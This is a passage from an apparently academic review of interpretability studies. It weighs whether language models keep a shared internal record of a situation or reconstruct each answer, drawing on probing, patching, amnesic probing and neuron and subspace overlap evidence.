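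A crude rule of naming the old place after "thinks" accounts for much of this. Before fine-tuning, Olmo2 13b scored above chance on false beliefs only when the sentence contained a verb like "thinks". It scored below chance when the passage ended "David goes to get the wine from the". The verb also made the model more likely to name the old place in stories where David had watched the move and so knew the new place.

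These results suggest that the model answers each question with a separate procedure that relies on shortcuts. But they could also fit a shared state, because the model was more likely to get Marta's belief wrong when David had a false belief. It may represent that someone in the story has outdated information, without representing who, and use that state to answer both questions. Or the sentence about David's absence may affect each answer separately. The answers alone don't show which explanation is right, and the passages were built from only 12 templates, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of story.

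### A correct state behind a wrong answer

Inconsistent answers alone don't show that a model computes each answer afresh, mainly because the model may have a correct record and read it incorrectly for one of the questions.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested models on causal questions whose text contradicts common sense, such as one set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. When eight models had to answer 80 such questions with yes or no, they picked the answer that the text supports between 35 and 53 per cent of the time. A probe on the model's state at the last token of the prompt recovered that answer with at least 0.969 accuracy in every model. The form of the reply also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 26 to 99 per cent when it could choose between two arrows, one from cause to effect and one the other way. The correct arrow seems to have been option A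 every time, which might inflate the score, though the model chose A less than 40 per cent of the time when A stood for "yes".

Ding and Zhang then tried to repair the answers. For 42 items that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong, they replaced the last token's state in the final layer with the state from an ordinary item that the model had got right. This corrected 57.1 per cent of the answers, compared with 31.0 per cent when the state came from a random item. But after the final layer the model only converts the state into words, so the patched run gives the ordinary item's answer, and 57.1 per cent is how often that answer was also right for the failed item. The result therefore doesn't show that the failed item's own state contained the right answer.

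Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's results were partly confounded with question format, and they rest their case on tighter controls. In the largest control, which used six template families, Qwen2.5-14B answered every yes/no question correctly, so there was no gap left to explain. A probe fitted on one wording also had a mean accuracy of only 0.672 on four others, where chance is 0.5, which weakens the claim that all the wordings share one representation.

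*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) has a cleaner design. It uses pairs of messages in which someone tells the model about something they have made. Both messages in a pair end identically ("Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."), and only an earlier clause shows whether the sender wants recognition or criticism. In all six models, a probe distinguished the two wishes perfectly on phrasings it had not seen, while a classifier that used only the words performed at chance. Three of the models still often gave unrequested feedback. Qwen2.5-3B respected the wish for recognition in 65 per cent of its replies. Kwon raised this to 98 per cent by adding a direction fitted to the distinction to the model's residual stream, and none of 48 random directions of the same size changed its behaviour as much.

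Even so, the direction may push the model towards praise instead of helping it use what it already represents. In two Qwen models, the same steering also reduced the share of replies giving feedback to senders who had asked for it, from around 80 to around 10 per cent. Kwon also reports that, for senders who wanted either sympathy or practical help, steering did no better than random directions, although a probe could identify which they wanted with accuracies from 0.71 to 0.86.

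More fundamentally, the reply adds no support for a shared state. Both studies read the model's state at the last token of the prompt, which in Ding and Zhang's case comes after the question. The probe could just as well have found Zᵢ, an intermediate result computed for that one question, which the model then failed to turn into the right word. Bad readout can affect reconstruction as easily as a shared record, so the reply shows only that inconsistent answers don't imply reconstruction.

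It is also possible to check whether readout is really at fault. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, and the model said yes to all of them. Villuri and colleagues then looked at the margin

m = score("yes") − score("no")

where the scores are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. The model says yes whenever m is above zero. A valid conclusion had a higher margin than an invalid one in 89 per cent of random pairs, and a probe on the internal state reached 96 per cent. The information had got nearly all the way to the answer, but every margin was above zero. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent, with no access to the model's internals.

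If the margin separates right answers from wrong ones, as here, the threshold causes the errors. If only the probe separates them, the information is present but does not reach the answer. If neither does, there is probably no information to recover. Villuri and colleagues found this last pattern when the model had to follow long paths through a grid (54 and 58 per cent).

This check is relevant to the story of David and Marta, because Rivière and colleagues also use a fixed threshold of zero. The word "thinks" may shift every answer towards the old place, and the model might still rank the stories correctly. But a uniform shift can't explain why David's belief affects the answer about Marta. That mistake varies from story to story, so moving the threshold would not remove it.

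### What answers alone can settle

Answers alone cannot decide between the two accounts, however many there are, because both accounts can reproduce any set of answers. Suppose a model's answers are Yᵢ = h(X, Qᵢ) for some function h. The shared account reproduces all of them, including contradictory ones, if Z is a complete record of the story and f does the rest of the computation. Reconstruction also reproduces them if Zᵢ is the finished answer to question i. Using answers to distinguish the accounts therefore requires an assumption about readout, for instance that it is about equally reliable for every question, and the evidence from yes/no questions makes that a poor assumption.

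Behaviour can still rule out that a model has a correct record and also reads it reliably for every question. If Olmo2 13b did both for who did what, its answers about David and Marta would be right, and they aren't. Behaviour can also show that information is available to a model. If a model produces a capital city after "is" but not after a colon, missing information can't explain the failure.

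These tests become less useful as models improve, because they rely on finding questions on which a model contradicts itself. A model that answers every question correctly produces no contradictions to study. Most of the models tested here are small and already old.

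## Probing: is the answer present before the question is asked?

Researchers can use a probe to test for the record directly. Because of the causal mask, a probe on a story token reads only what the model worked out before it had the question. If a probe could read "coin in the tin" and "key in the drawer" at the end of the coin story, the model would at least have the record that the shared account requires. If every probe failed, that would favour reconstruction, though how strongly would depend on where the researchers looked and what kind of probe they used.

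### Seven boxes

The most detailed attempt is the box study by Tang and colleagues. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and then gives up to twelve operations, such as "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2" or "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". It ends with an unfinished sentence, "Box 1 contains the", which serves as the question. If Box 1 started with only a peach and these three operations were applied, the correct completion would be the peach, the watch and the apple.

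They tested four hypotheses, with H1 competing against H2, and H3 against H4:

| | What the model does | What a probe should find |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Updates the contents of all boxes as it processes the text | The place of every object, in a single vector |
| H2 | Collects the contents of one box once the question names it | The contents of that box only |
| H3 | Applies the operations one after another, layer by layer, at the last token | Older states of the box in earlier layers |
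| H4 | Combines all the operations at once at the last token | Older states in the same layers as the final one, but less clearly |

For H1 and H2, they trained three sets of linear probes on the residual stream at the last token, "the". A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each possible label and picks the label with the highest sum. Each set had one probe for each of the 100 possible objects. A global probe predicts which box the object is in, or that it is in none of them, which makes eight options. A local probe predicts whether the object is in the box named in the question. A mention probe predicts only whether the text has mentioned the object. Most of the 100 objects are absent from any one story, so a probe could score well by always predicting "absent". The figures below therefore count only objects that the story mentions.

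In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes scored below 0.3 in every layer (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes scored close to 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). The mention probes also did well, so the vector holds some information about the whole story, but that information isn't organised by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. Even the global probes' modest gain over chance may come mostly from the queried box. If the objects are spread evenly, a probe that placed the queried box's objects correctly and guessed the rest would score 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/8, or 0.25.

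For H3 and H4, Tang and colleagues trained probes to read what the queried box had held before its last operation, before the one prior to that, and so on. The older states were readable around the same layers as the final contents, not earlier, and with lower accuracy. One would expect this if the vector held only the final contents and these overlapped with the older ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models don't keep a running record and instead collect the relevant information in parallel once the question names a box, which is query-local reconstruction in the terms used here.

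### Where the probes looked

The main comparison uses a token that comes after the question has named a box, which weakens the inference. A model with a perfect record spread over the story would not need to copy all of it to "the". It would copy only the contents of Box 1, so the local probes would succeed and the global probes would fail, as they did. H1 is therefore narrower than the shared account, just as a belief state is.

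Tang and colleagues also probed the other tokens of the question and the full stop before it, which ends the last operation, but got their best results at "the". So apparently no single vector at the end of the story lets a linear probe read the whole arrangement. This is better evidence against a compact record than the comparison at "the".

For a record spread over the story, a natural place is the box number in each operation. When the model reaches the final "1" in "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", it has seen everything that determines the contents of Box 1 at that moment, and it could store the full list there. The probes for this gave the following results in CodeLlama-13B:

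| Token | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

Recall is the share of the box's objects that the probes identified, and precision is the share of the identified objects that were actually in the box. The accuracy figures look similar only because most of the objects mentioned are not in the box in question. In Llama-3.1-70B, recall at the operations was higher (51 per cent), but precision was still only 15 per cent.

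These probes at the box numbers used only the last layer. Each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer before it, so no later token receives the last layer's output. The model couldn't use a record there to answer the question, and failing to find one there is only weak evidence that the model has none. Tang and colleagues chose the last layer because the probes at "the" did best near the end of the network. But the model produces its answer at "the", and the best layer for probing story tokens may be different. In the same study, other probes found information about removed objects at story tokens mainly around layers 5 to 10.

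Another of their checks partly fills the gap. They trained probes at the box numbers to classify every object-box pair so far by whether the object had never been in the box, was in it now, or had been removed. The probes worked well for the pair in the current sentence, but when they had to cover all the earlier pairs too, accuracy fell almost to chance (one third). The model therefore doesn't seem to accumulate a record at the box numbers from one sentence to the next.

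This test would miss a record that stores each object's location at that object's latest mention. But each operation names both the object and its new box, so such a record would be almost indistinguishable from the wording of the sentence. Editing the stored context would test for it more directly than reading from single tokens.

The probes could also have failed to find a record because they ran on prompts without worked examples, where the models often got the boxes' contents wrong. On these prompts, CodeLlama-13B gave the exact contents of a non-empty box in 2 to 29 per cent of cases, depending on how many operations affected it. Llama-3.1-70B was right in 26 to 56 per cent of cases with empty boxes included, but in 57 to 91 per cent when the prompt contained two worked examples. Tang and colleagues note that worked examples may change the mechanism.

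Small models trained on state tracking behave differently. In earlier work that Tang and colleagues cite, models fine-tuned on sequences of permutations combined the steps through their layers, and models trained on Othello moves represent the board. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) points out that the work on tracking algorithms shows that transformers can do this, but not that they do it for ordinary language. Tang and colleagues suspect that the text explains the difference. Their stories name every object that an operation affects, so a model can find the relevant names afterwards. It can't do this with a series of permutations, because the final order may appear nowhere in the input. By this reasoning, a model might track state through permutations but reconstruct it for stories.

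### A value that ordinary probes miss

A linear probe can also fail when the information is present but not linearly encoded. For example, a hypothetical model might represent "coin in the tin" by giving two features the same sign and "coin in the drawer" by giving them opposite signs. No weighted sum of the two features separates these cases, but a later layer could easily separate them.

A value can be hard to find even when it is present in linear form. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, took arithmetic word problems and made ten copies of each that differed only in the last digit of one number, so any difference between their states at the last token of the prompt had to come from that digit. A probe trained on these differences identified the digit with a mean accuracy between 0.79 and 0.88 in three models and higher in a fourth, compared with 0.1 by chance. A standard probe,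 which sees one prompt at a time, had an accuracy between 0.12 and 0.27. Training the standard probe on 45,000 questions raised its accuracy to 0.52 at best.

This shows that a standard probe's failure is weak evidence that information is absent, but it is probably not a reason to think the probe missed a hidden record in the box stories. The gap appeared when the probe was applied to new kinds of question. On bare additions, which differ only in their numbers, the standard probe read both numbers at 0.96 to 1.00. The box stories are closer to the additions because they follow one template, and the local probes succeeded on them with the same amount of training.

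### An object removed from every box

The box study also provides evidence about what the model does prepare in advance. To see how the model handles removal, Tang and colleagues compared its scores for an object with and without a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". The sentence tended to raise the scores of all the objects in the story, but it raised the jar's score least, so the jar fell in the ranking. This also happened, to a smaller degree, when the question was about a different box from the one in the sentence.

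They suspected that the model attaches a tag to the removed object that suppresses it later, and trained probes to find it. The probes could read the tag at both the object's name and the box number, more accurately at the box number. They then erased the tag by removing the part of the vector that the probe responds to. Erasing it at the object's name in an early layer made the model list the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number did not, even when they did so in many layers or pushed the vector towards the opposite label. The model thus uses a tag that means "the jar was removed" and ignores a more specific one that means "the jar was removed from Box 2".

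In the original stories this shortcut does no harm, since no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three situations missing from the original test, and wrote 300 stories for each. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% |
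| Two boxes hold the same kind of object and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object and later puts it back | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag restored the object in 59 to 74 per cent of the failures in the first two situations. It helped less with objects that the text had put back (24 per cent in CodeLlama-13B), probably because the model also has to get the order of the operations right.

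A model that read its answers from a correct record of the boxes would not omit a hat from Box 3's contents because someone tried to remove it from Box 0. So these failures are good evidence against such a record, whether or not a linear probe could have found one. But they are much rarer in the larger model, and both models are old.

The tag doesn't fit either account neatly. The model computes it before the question, and it affects answers about every box, which suggests a shared state. But it encodes little more than the fact that the word "remove" applies to this object, which is already explicit in the sentence. It may reflect only that wording, rather than something the model derived from several sentences.

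In the same study, when erasing the corresponding tag for an added object made CodeLlama-13B name the wrong objects, the model usually still named the same number of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that it tracks the number separately, which would put "What is in the box?" and "How many things are in the box?" in different blocks of a transfer matrix. However, they only asked questions of the first kind.

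### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

The probe read the tag best at the box number, but erasing the tag there had no effect, so a probe's success can be misleading. Erasing information to see whether behaviour changes is called amnesic probing, after *Amnesic Probing* (2020). *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out a full test in four steps. The researcher checks that the information is present, removes it and looks for a drop in performance, compares this with the drop from removing the same amount of random information, and adds the original information back to see whether performance recovers. Without the random comparison, a drop could simply mean that the edit damaged the vector.

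Unused information is common partly because a transformer passes so much forward. In one of the models Merin studied, the minimal-pair probe could decode a colour word in an irrelevant sentence almost perfectly from the model's state at the last token. Any value that depends on the words of the prompt may become decodable in the same way, whether or not the model uses it.

Merin also gives an example where the model clearly uses the value, but at a different token. Qwen2.5-7B had to complete "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". This requires the country, which the prompt never names. At the last token, a simple readout identified the country with 0.92 to 1.00 accuracy from layer 12 onwards. Yet replacing the whole vector there with one from a prompt about another country had no effect on the answer at any layer tested up to layer 20. At the city's name, replacing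 only the directions for the country changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79 per cent of pairs. The prompt asks for a capital before it names the city, so the result doesn't show that the model would have worked out the country without knowing the question.

Models can also fail to use information they need. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports trials in which a model chose the wrong value from several in its context. A probe on the final layer still recovered the correct value in 74 per cent of these trials, compared with about 2 per cent expected by chance.

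### Copied digits and computed values

When a probe finds an answer before the question, it may have found only the values needed to compute that answer. Merin examined this with problems like "a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3; a?". A model could work out that b is 5 at the "3", before the question about a appears. In Qwen2.5-7B, a standard probe read b with an accuracy of 0.64 before the model had written anything, although Kudo and colleagues had argued that language models compute such sub-answers only while they write out their reasoning.

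A linear probe could guess the sum of 2 and 3 better than chance even from a vector that held the two digits separately. Merin therefore compared a probe given the model's vector with the same kind of probe given only the two digits. The probe given the model's vector scored 0.12 to 0.38 higher at the positions tested, so the model had combined the digits in some way early on.

That combination need not be their sum. A model that computes b should represent 2 + 3 in an addition and 2 − 3 in a subtraction, so Merin also compared problems that differed only in the sign. The vectors did not clearly follow the sign. But in another experiment, the same test gave an equally unclear result three tokens before the model wrote a correct b, so this result is not good evidence that b is absent.

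Merin then tested what the model uses by taking pairs of problems and replacing the vector at the end of b's equation in one problem with the vector from its partner. In a format where the model goes on to write b, it wrote the partner's value in 96 per cent of pairs. Replacing only the directions that carry the copied digit also produced the partner's value in 96 per cent. Replacing the directions for b, after removing whatever they shared with the copied digit, produced it in 2 per cent.

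The 96 per cent is less surprising than it looks, because the token at the end of the equation is the digit itself (the "3" in the example), so replacing its directions is close to editing the prompt. Merin treats the 2 per cent as descriptive only, because the vectors had not passed the test of following the sign at any position. Under the study's own rule, the figure is also neither a clear effect nor a clear absence. Still, the later computation apparently took almost nothing from this token except the digit. An experimenter who had replaced the whole vector and seen b change could easily have concluded that the model had computed b in advance.

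A further experiment doesn't depend on finding the right directions. The model had to answer at once, without writing b. Merin paired problems that had the same answer but different values of b and of the number added to it. If the model had carried b forward as a separate value, putting the partner's b into the first problem would produce an answer that belongs to neither. Merin replaced the complete vectors in every layer at all five tokens between b's equation and the position where the answer begins, and the predicted answer appeared in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of pairs. It appeared in 88 to 90 per cent when Merin instead replaced the vectors at the digit that differed between the two problems.

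So the model does not carry b past its equation. It returns to the digits to produce the answer, and depends on them through layer 23 of 28. This supports reconstruction, and the replacement test would have detected even a nonlinear code in those five tokens, which a probe could have missed. However, in pairs with different answers, the same replacement produced the partner's answer in about 8 per cent of cases, mostly because of the equals sign just before the answer. The last digit of b's equation may also hold a weak trace of b. Finally, the test covered only single-digit sums in one model, which may have memorised the answer for each combination of digits and so not need to compute b.

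### One fact in many wordings

If different wordings of a question reach the same stored content, they should produce similar internal states. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* on 16 models with 4,411 facts and mathematical problems. They varied each question's phrasing, format, surrounding context and language, and recorded the model's internal state just before the answer.

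A change of format or language tends to move all the states in a similar way. Shi and colleagues estimated this common movement from other items and removed it. What remained is the drift d of a single item, which they divided by the typical distance between two different items of the same type. Their stability score is

LSS = 1 / (1 + d)

with d averaged over the later layers. A score of 0.5 means that rewording a question moves its state as far as the typical distance to a different item.

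The common movement made up 93 to 96 per cent of the squared drift in the tests where it was measured, so most of the change reflects how the question is asked rather than the particular fact. But the remainder is still large. Average scores on factual questions ranged from 0.302 for OLMo-2-1B to 0.638 for Llama3-70B, and nine of the 16 models scored below 0.5. In those nine, a reworded question typically ended up further from the original than a question about another fact did. The ranking of the models depends a good deal on the distance measure, so the individual scores deserve less weight than the general pattern.

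The drift is somewhat related to accuracy. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had first answered a question correctly, it answered new versions correctly 83.8 per cent of the time if their states were stable and 66.3 per cent if they weren't. Familiar facts might well have more stable states and also be easier to recall, so the drift may not cause the errors.

Shi and colleagues then replaced the state at the last token of a reworded question with the state from the original. In the last quarter of the layers, this gave the right answer in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent when the state came from a different fact of the same type. The state is close to the finished answer by then, so copying it is almost the same as copying the answer. The result at 40 to 50 per cent of the depth is more informative. There the two figures were 38 and 36 per cent, so it hardly mattered which fact the state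 came from. Presumably the model had not yet moved the fact to the last token and could still retrieve it from the words of the question.

These results don't distinguish between the two accounts. Every wording of an item is a request for the same information, and reconstruction also predicts similar states when the model runs the same procedure on the same content. The drift is hard to reconcile with a single vector per fact, but distinguishing between the accounts would require comparing different questions about one fact.

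### Probes moved from one task to another

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared 25 tasks, from arithmetic to film recommendations. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason in writing and saved the state at every token of the reasoning. They then copied each state into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was right and "failed" if it was wrong, and trained a linear probe to predict this label from the state alone.

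A probe can do well on such a task for uninteresting reasons. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that many later studies have adopted. It comes from work on grammar, where a probe for parts of speech might just memorise that "walk" is a verb, to take an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, relabels the text accordingly and trains the same kind of probe on the result. Then

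selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If the difference is small, memorising could explain the probe's success. The check assumes that the model's vectors contain nothing that helps with the random labels, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. A vector that identifies the word makes any fixed label for that word easy to learn. One of the paper's probes scored 74 per cent on random labels and looked unselective, although another test had suggested the opposite.

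The control therefore has to match the shortcut that a probe might take. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiments, the likely shortcut was position, because states from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. They shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so that a control probe could learn only how often states at each position recover the answer. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen state that recovers the answer above a randomly chosen one that fails, which is 0.5 by chance. On their own tasks, the real probes averaged 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen, while the control probes averaged 0.552 and 0.532, so position explains little of the result.

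They then tested each probe on the other 24 tasks. In both models, the probes scored above chance in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks. This count overstates how much the tasks share, because even a score of 0.51 counts as above chance, and the means were only 0.663 for Llama and 0.630 for Qwen. With chance as the control, these means give sharing indices of 0.49 and 0.44. Transfer was somewhat better between tasks of the same type (0.71 and 0.67) than between types (0.65 and 0.62), and in Llama it was weakest to and from arithmetic.

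The label here marks only whether a state is good enough to produce the right answer, not what that answer is or what situation it concerns. A probe could read the label across tasks by detecting a common signal that the model has nearly finished its reasoning, even if the model worked out every answer separately. The states also all come after the question, because they are taken from written reasoning.

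Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried to improve answers using the difference between the two kinds of state. For each question, they built a direction from its own recovering and failed states and turned the last state of the prompt towards it. Mean accuracy rose from 46 to 85 per cent in Llama and from 52 to 86 per cent in Qwen. However, building these directions requires knowing which states lead to the right answer. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy was 46 per cent in Llama and 50 per cent in Qwen, no better than without intervention.

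## Overlap: do different tasks use the same components and subspaces?

A probe shows what information a vector holds, but not which parts of the model put it there. To find out whether tasks use the same components or subspaces, researchers can identify the heads, neurons or directions that matter most for each task and count how many the tasks share. A large overlap would refute the strong null but not the weak null, under which the model can run the same components afresh for every question.

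### Measures and chance levels

Three measures are common, and each has its own chance level:

| Measure | Definition | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | components in both sets ÷ components in either set | p / (2 − p), if each set holds a share p of all components |
| Overlap coefficient | components in both sets ÷ size of the smaller set | size of the larger set ÷ number of all components |
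| Subspace overlap | ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖² ÷ the smaller of the two dimensions | the larger of the two dimensions ÷ d |

In the last row, the columns of Q_A are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, the columns of Q_B do the same for the other, and d is the number of entries in each of the model's vectors. The measure is 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one.

The choice of measure matters when the sets differ in size. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,024 heads matter for one task and 100 matter for another, including all 20 of the first set. The overlap coefficient is then 100 per cent and the Jaccard overlap is 20 per cent. For random sets of the same sizes, they would be about 10 and 2 per cent on average.

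These chance levels assume that every component is equally likely to matter, which isn't true of real models. Some neurons matter for almost any prompt, and activations vary far more along some directions than others. Two unrelated tasks will therefore overlap more than chance levels predict. A fairer baseline is the overlap between tasks that should have little in common, or between subspaces fitted to ordinary text.

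### Neurons for 46 tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, covering six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

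Patching every neuron separately would take too long, so Han and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect with attribution patching. This method multiplies the difference in the neuron's activation between the two problems by the gradient of the model's preference for one answer over the other. The gradient measures how fast that preference changes as the activation changes, so the product approximates the effect of patching. They then kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task.

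Tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9 per cent, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains. Random sets of this size would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.05 per cent, so even an arithmetic task and a social one share far more neurons than expected by chance. This counts against the strong null, unless the shared neurons are just those that matter for any prompt. Han and colleagues also used an algorithm to group the tasks by overlap alone, and the groups largely matched the four domains. Shared vocabulary doesn't seem to fully explain this grouping, because in GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, the language tasks formed a separate group but the three kinds of reasoning did not.

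They also tested the neurons causally. While the model worked on one task, they took the top neurons for another task and set them to the values they have on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 per cent when they didn't. The language neurons were the most selective, with a drop of 20.4 per cent in their own domain and less than 0.5 per cent in others. The social neurons had the smallest effect on their own domain, where accuracy fell by 7.9 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent in others.

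The result is a transfer matrix with four blocks, but its entries measure the damage caused by replacing values. The replacement values came from another version of the same problem, so the experiment never moved content from one task to another, and the blocks are evidence only of shared mechanisms.

The low overlap between domains is equally weak evidence against a common record. The tasks did not concern the same situations, and a model could use different neurons to read a single record when answering two questions about one situation. In the coin story, counting resembles arithmetic and finding the coin resembles physical reasoning. Given Han and colleagues' results, the model would probably use partly different neurons for the two questions whether or not it has a record of the scene.

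A component can also rank highly because it passes on a signal that originates elsewhere. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, address this by comparing a base model with a copy that has had further training in following instructions. They copy the weights of one head or neuron from the trained model into the base model and keep the prompt the same. The score of a component c is

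E(c) = average over prompts of [F(base with c replaced) − F(base)] / [F(trained) − F(base)]

where F measures how closely an internal state points in the direction that distinguishes prompts with an instruction from the same prompts without it. A score of 1 would mean that this component's weights alone restore the whole difference. Sun and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which early components are the likely sources of the signal, heads in the middle layers collect and route it, and later components turn it into output. If other abilities have a similar structure, two tasks could share the heads in the middle, where many signals pass through, and have entirely different sources. An overlap based on activations would not reveal this.

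### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared two ways of prompting a model to do the same task. An instruction prompt describes the task ("The capital city of Japan is"), while an example prompt demonstrates it ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). They looked for heads whose output describes the task. They applied the model's last step directly to each head's output, which turns the vector into a ranking of words. They call a head a *lexical task head* for a style of prompt if, in at least 10 per cent of such prompts, one of its top ten words is on a list of terms for the task, such as "city" or "capital".

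On prompts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly, the two styles shared an average of 73 per cent of a task's lexical task heads across 17 simple tasks. Similar tasks shared many heads, while unrelated tasks, such as translation and recalling facts, often had different ones. Some of the overlap between similar tasks results from how the heads are identified. The word lists for naming a park's country and naming a landmark's country are almost the same, so a head that produces "country" qualifies for both tasks.

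The same head can carry different information in two tasks, so counting shared heads is a poor measure of how much the tasks have in common. For example, one of these heads, in layer 16, would be counted as shared between naming a capital and naming the maker of a product, but it produces words like "cities" in the first task and words like "companies" in the second.

Yang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the heads' outputs are interchangeable. They averaged the outputs over many prompts, so that the average represented the task but no particular answer, then multiplied it by a suitable factor and patched it into bare prompts such as "Japan:". This made the model give the capital more often, and averages from instructions worked about as well as averages from examples. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though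 the two tasks share some of these heads. The patch recovered 10 to 90 per cent of normal performance, depending on the task, so in some tasks these heads are only a small part of the mechanism.

For a given task, then, both styles of prompt produce a common signal, which represents what the model has to find but contains none of the facts. A model that reconstructs each answer would need such a signal too, since it must represent the question before it can look up the answer. Yang and colleagues found that strengthening the lexical task heads made later heads, which retrieve facts about the subject, promote the right answer more strongly. The signal resembles the direction that Jang and colleagues transferred between requests, which triggered retrieval without supplying the fact.

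The study offers another explanation for the inconsistent answers in behavioural tests: a model can answer one wording correctly and fail on another while using the same heads for both. Prompts that the model answered correctly activated more of these heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts it got wrong. When Yang and colleagues scaled up the heads' output on the prompts it got wrong, some of the answers became correct.

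Conversely, different heads sometimes do the same job. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which function vectors, which also make a model perform a task, came from mostly different heads depending on whether the prompt contained an instruction or examples. The partly different heads in Tang and colleagues' box stories are another example. A model can therefore use a common format even when few heads are shared.

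### A subspace that many tasks use

Comparing subspaces gets around this, since different heads can write in the same directions. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DECODESHARE*, looked for directions that a model uses in many tasks while it writes an answer. They recorded states only in this phase and left aside the pass over the prompt. Their procedure, which has the same name as the paper, works as follows:

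1. Run the model on 128 prompts from each task and record its state at one layer for each new token.
2. Take the same number of states from every task, and subtract from each state the average for its task.
3. Pool all the states and find the perpendicular directions along which they vary most (principal component analysis). Keep the smallest number k of directions that account for 95 per cent of the variance.
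4. For each task t and direction i, compute r(t, i), the share of the task's variance within these k directions that lies along direction i.
5. Count the direction as shared if r(t, i) is at least 0.001 in every task.

In layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the third step keeps 2,989 of 4,096 directions. If a task's variance were spread evenly over them, each would account for 1/2,989 of it, so to count as shared, a direction must account for about three times that much in all eight tasks. In this model 109 directions met this threshold, or 2.7 per cent of the 4,096. Three other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had between 73 and 124 shared directions.

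To estimate how many directions would pass by chance, Shao and colleagues repeated the count on two kinds of altered data, keeping the tasks separate in both. They shuffled the data within each task 2,000 times. They also scrambled the data 200 times with orthogonal transformations, which preserve lengths and angles, and estimated the directions again each time. None of the altered datasets produced as many shared directions as the real data, and most produced close to none.

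The tasks thus vary along common directions more than chance would explain, but the number of shared directions depends heavily on the rule used to count them. Lowering the threshold tenfold makes 2,353 of Llama-2's directions count as shared, and raising it tenfold leaves only one. When Shao and colleagues used 13 tasks instead of eight, no direction in Llama-2 passed in all of them, though 35 passed in at least eight. The other three models kept between 56 and 122 shared directions. Shao and colleagues point out that one unusual task is enough to leave no directions shared by all the tasks.

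They also report that the k directions from the third step are stable, because those from only two tasks have an overlap of 0.92 with those from all eight. Much of this overlap is expected by chance. Two random subspaces of these sizes would have an overlap of 0.73, because the larger one fills nearly three quarters of the space. For states at the end of the prompt, the overlap is slightly lower, at 0.88, but it is much stronger evidence of stability because the subspaces there are small and random ones would overlap by only about 0.11.

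### Removing the shared directions and putting them back

The next step was to remove the shared directions while the model wrote its answer. If the columns of Q span the shared subspace, the edit changes a state h to

h′ = h − QQᵀh

Shao and colleagues estimated Q from all the tasks but one and tested it on the one left out, so that no task could influence its own result. Removing Q lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's average accuracy from 27.4 to 15.1 per cent, while removing a matched set of other directions left it at 27.1. Part of this drop came from how the model answered rather than from lost knowledge, because the edited model wrote longer texts and more often failed to give a recognisable answer. When the model only had to rank the possible answers, its average across eight tasks fell from about 40 to 34 per cent.

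Removing the shared directions might do damage simply because they carry much of the activation's size. To check this, Shao and colleagues removed 1,843 other directions that together carried about as much. Accuracy on a set of commonsense questions hardly changed (from 51.7 to 54.0 per cent), whereas removing the shared directions reduced it to 21.7 per cent. The damage therefore depends on which directions the edit removes.

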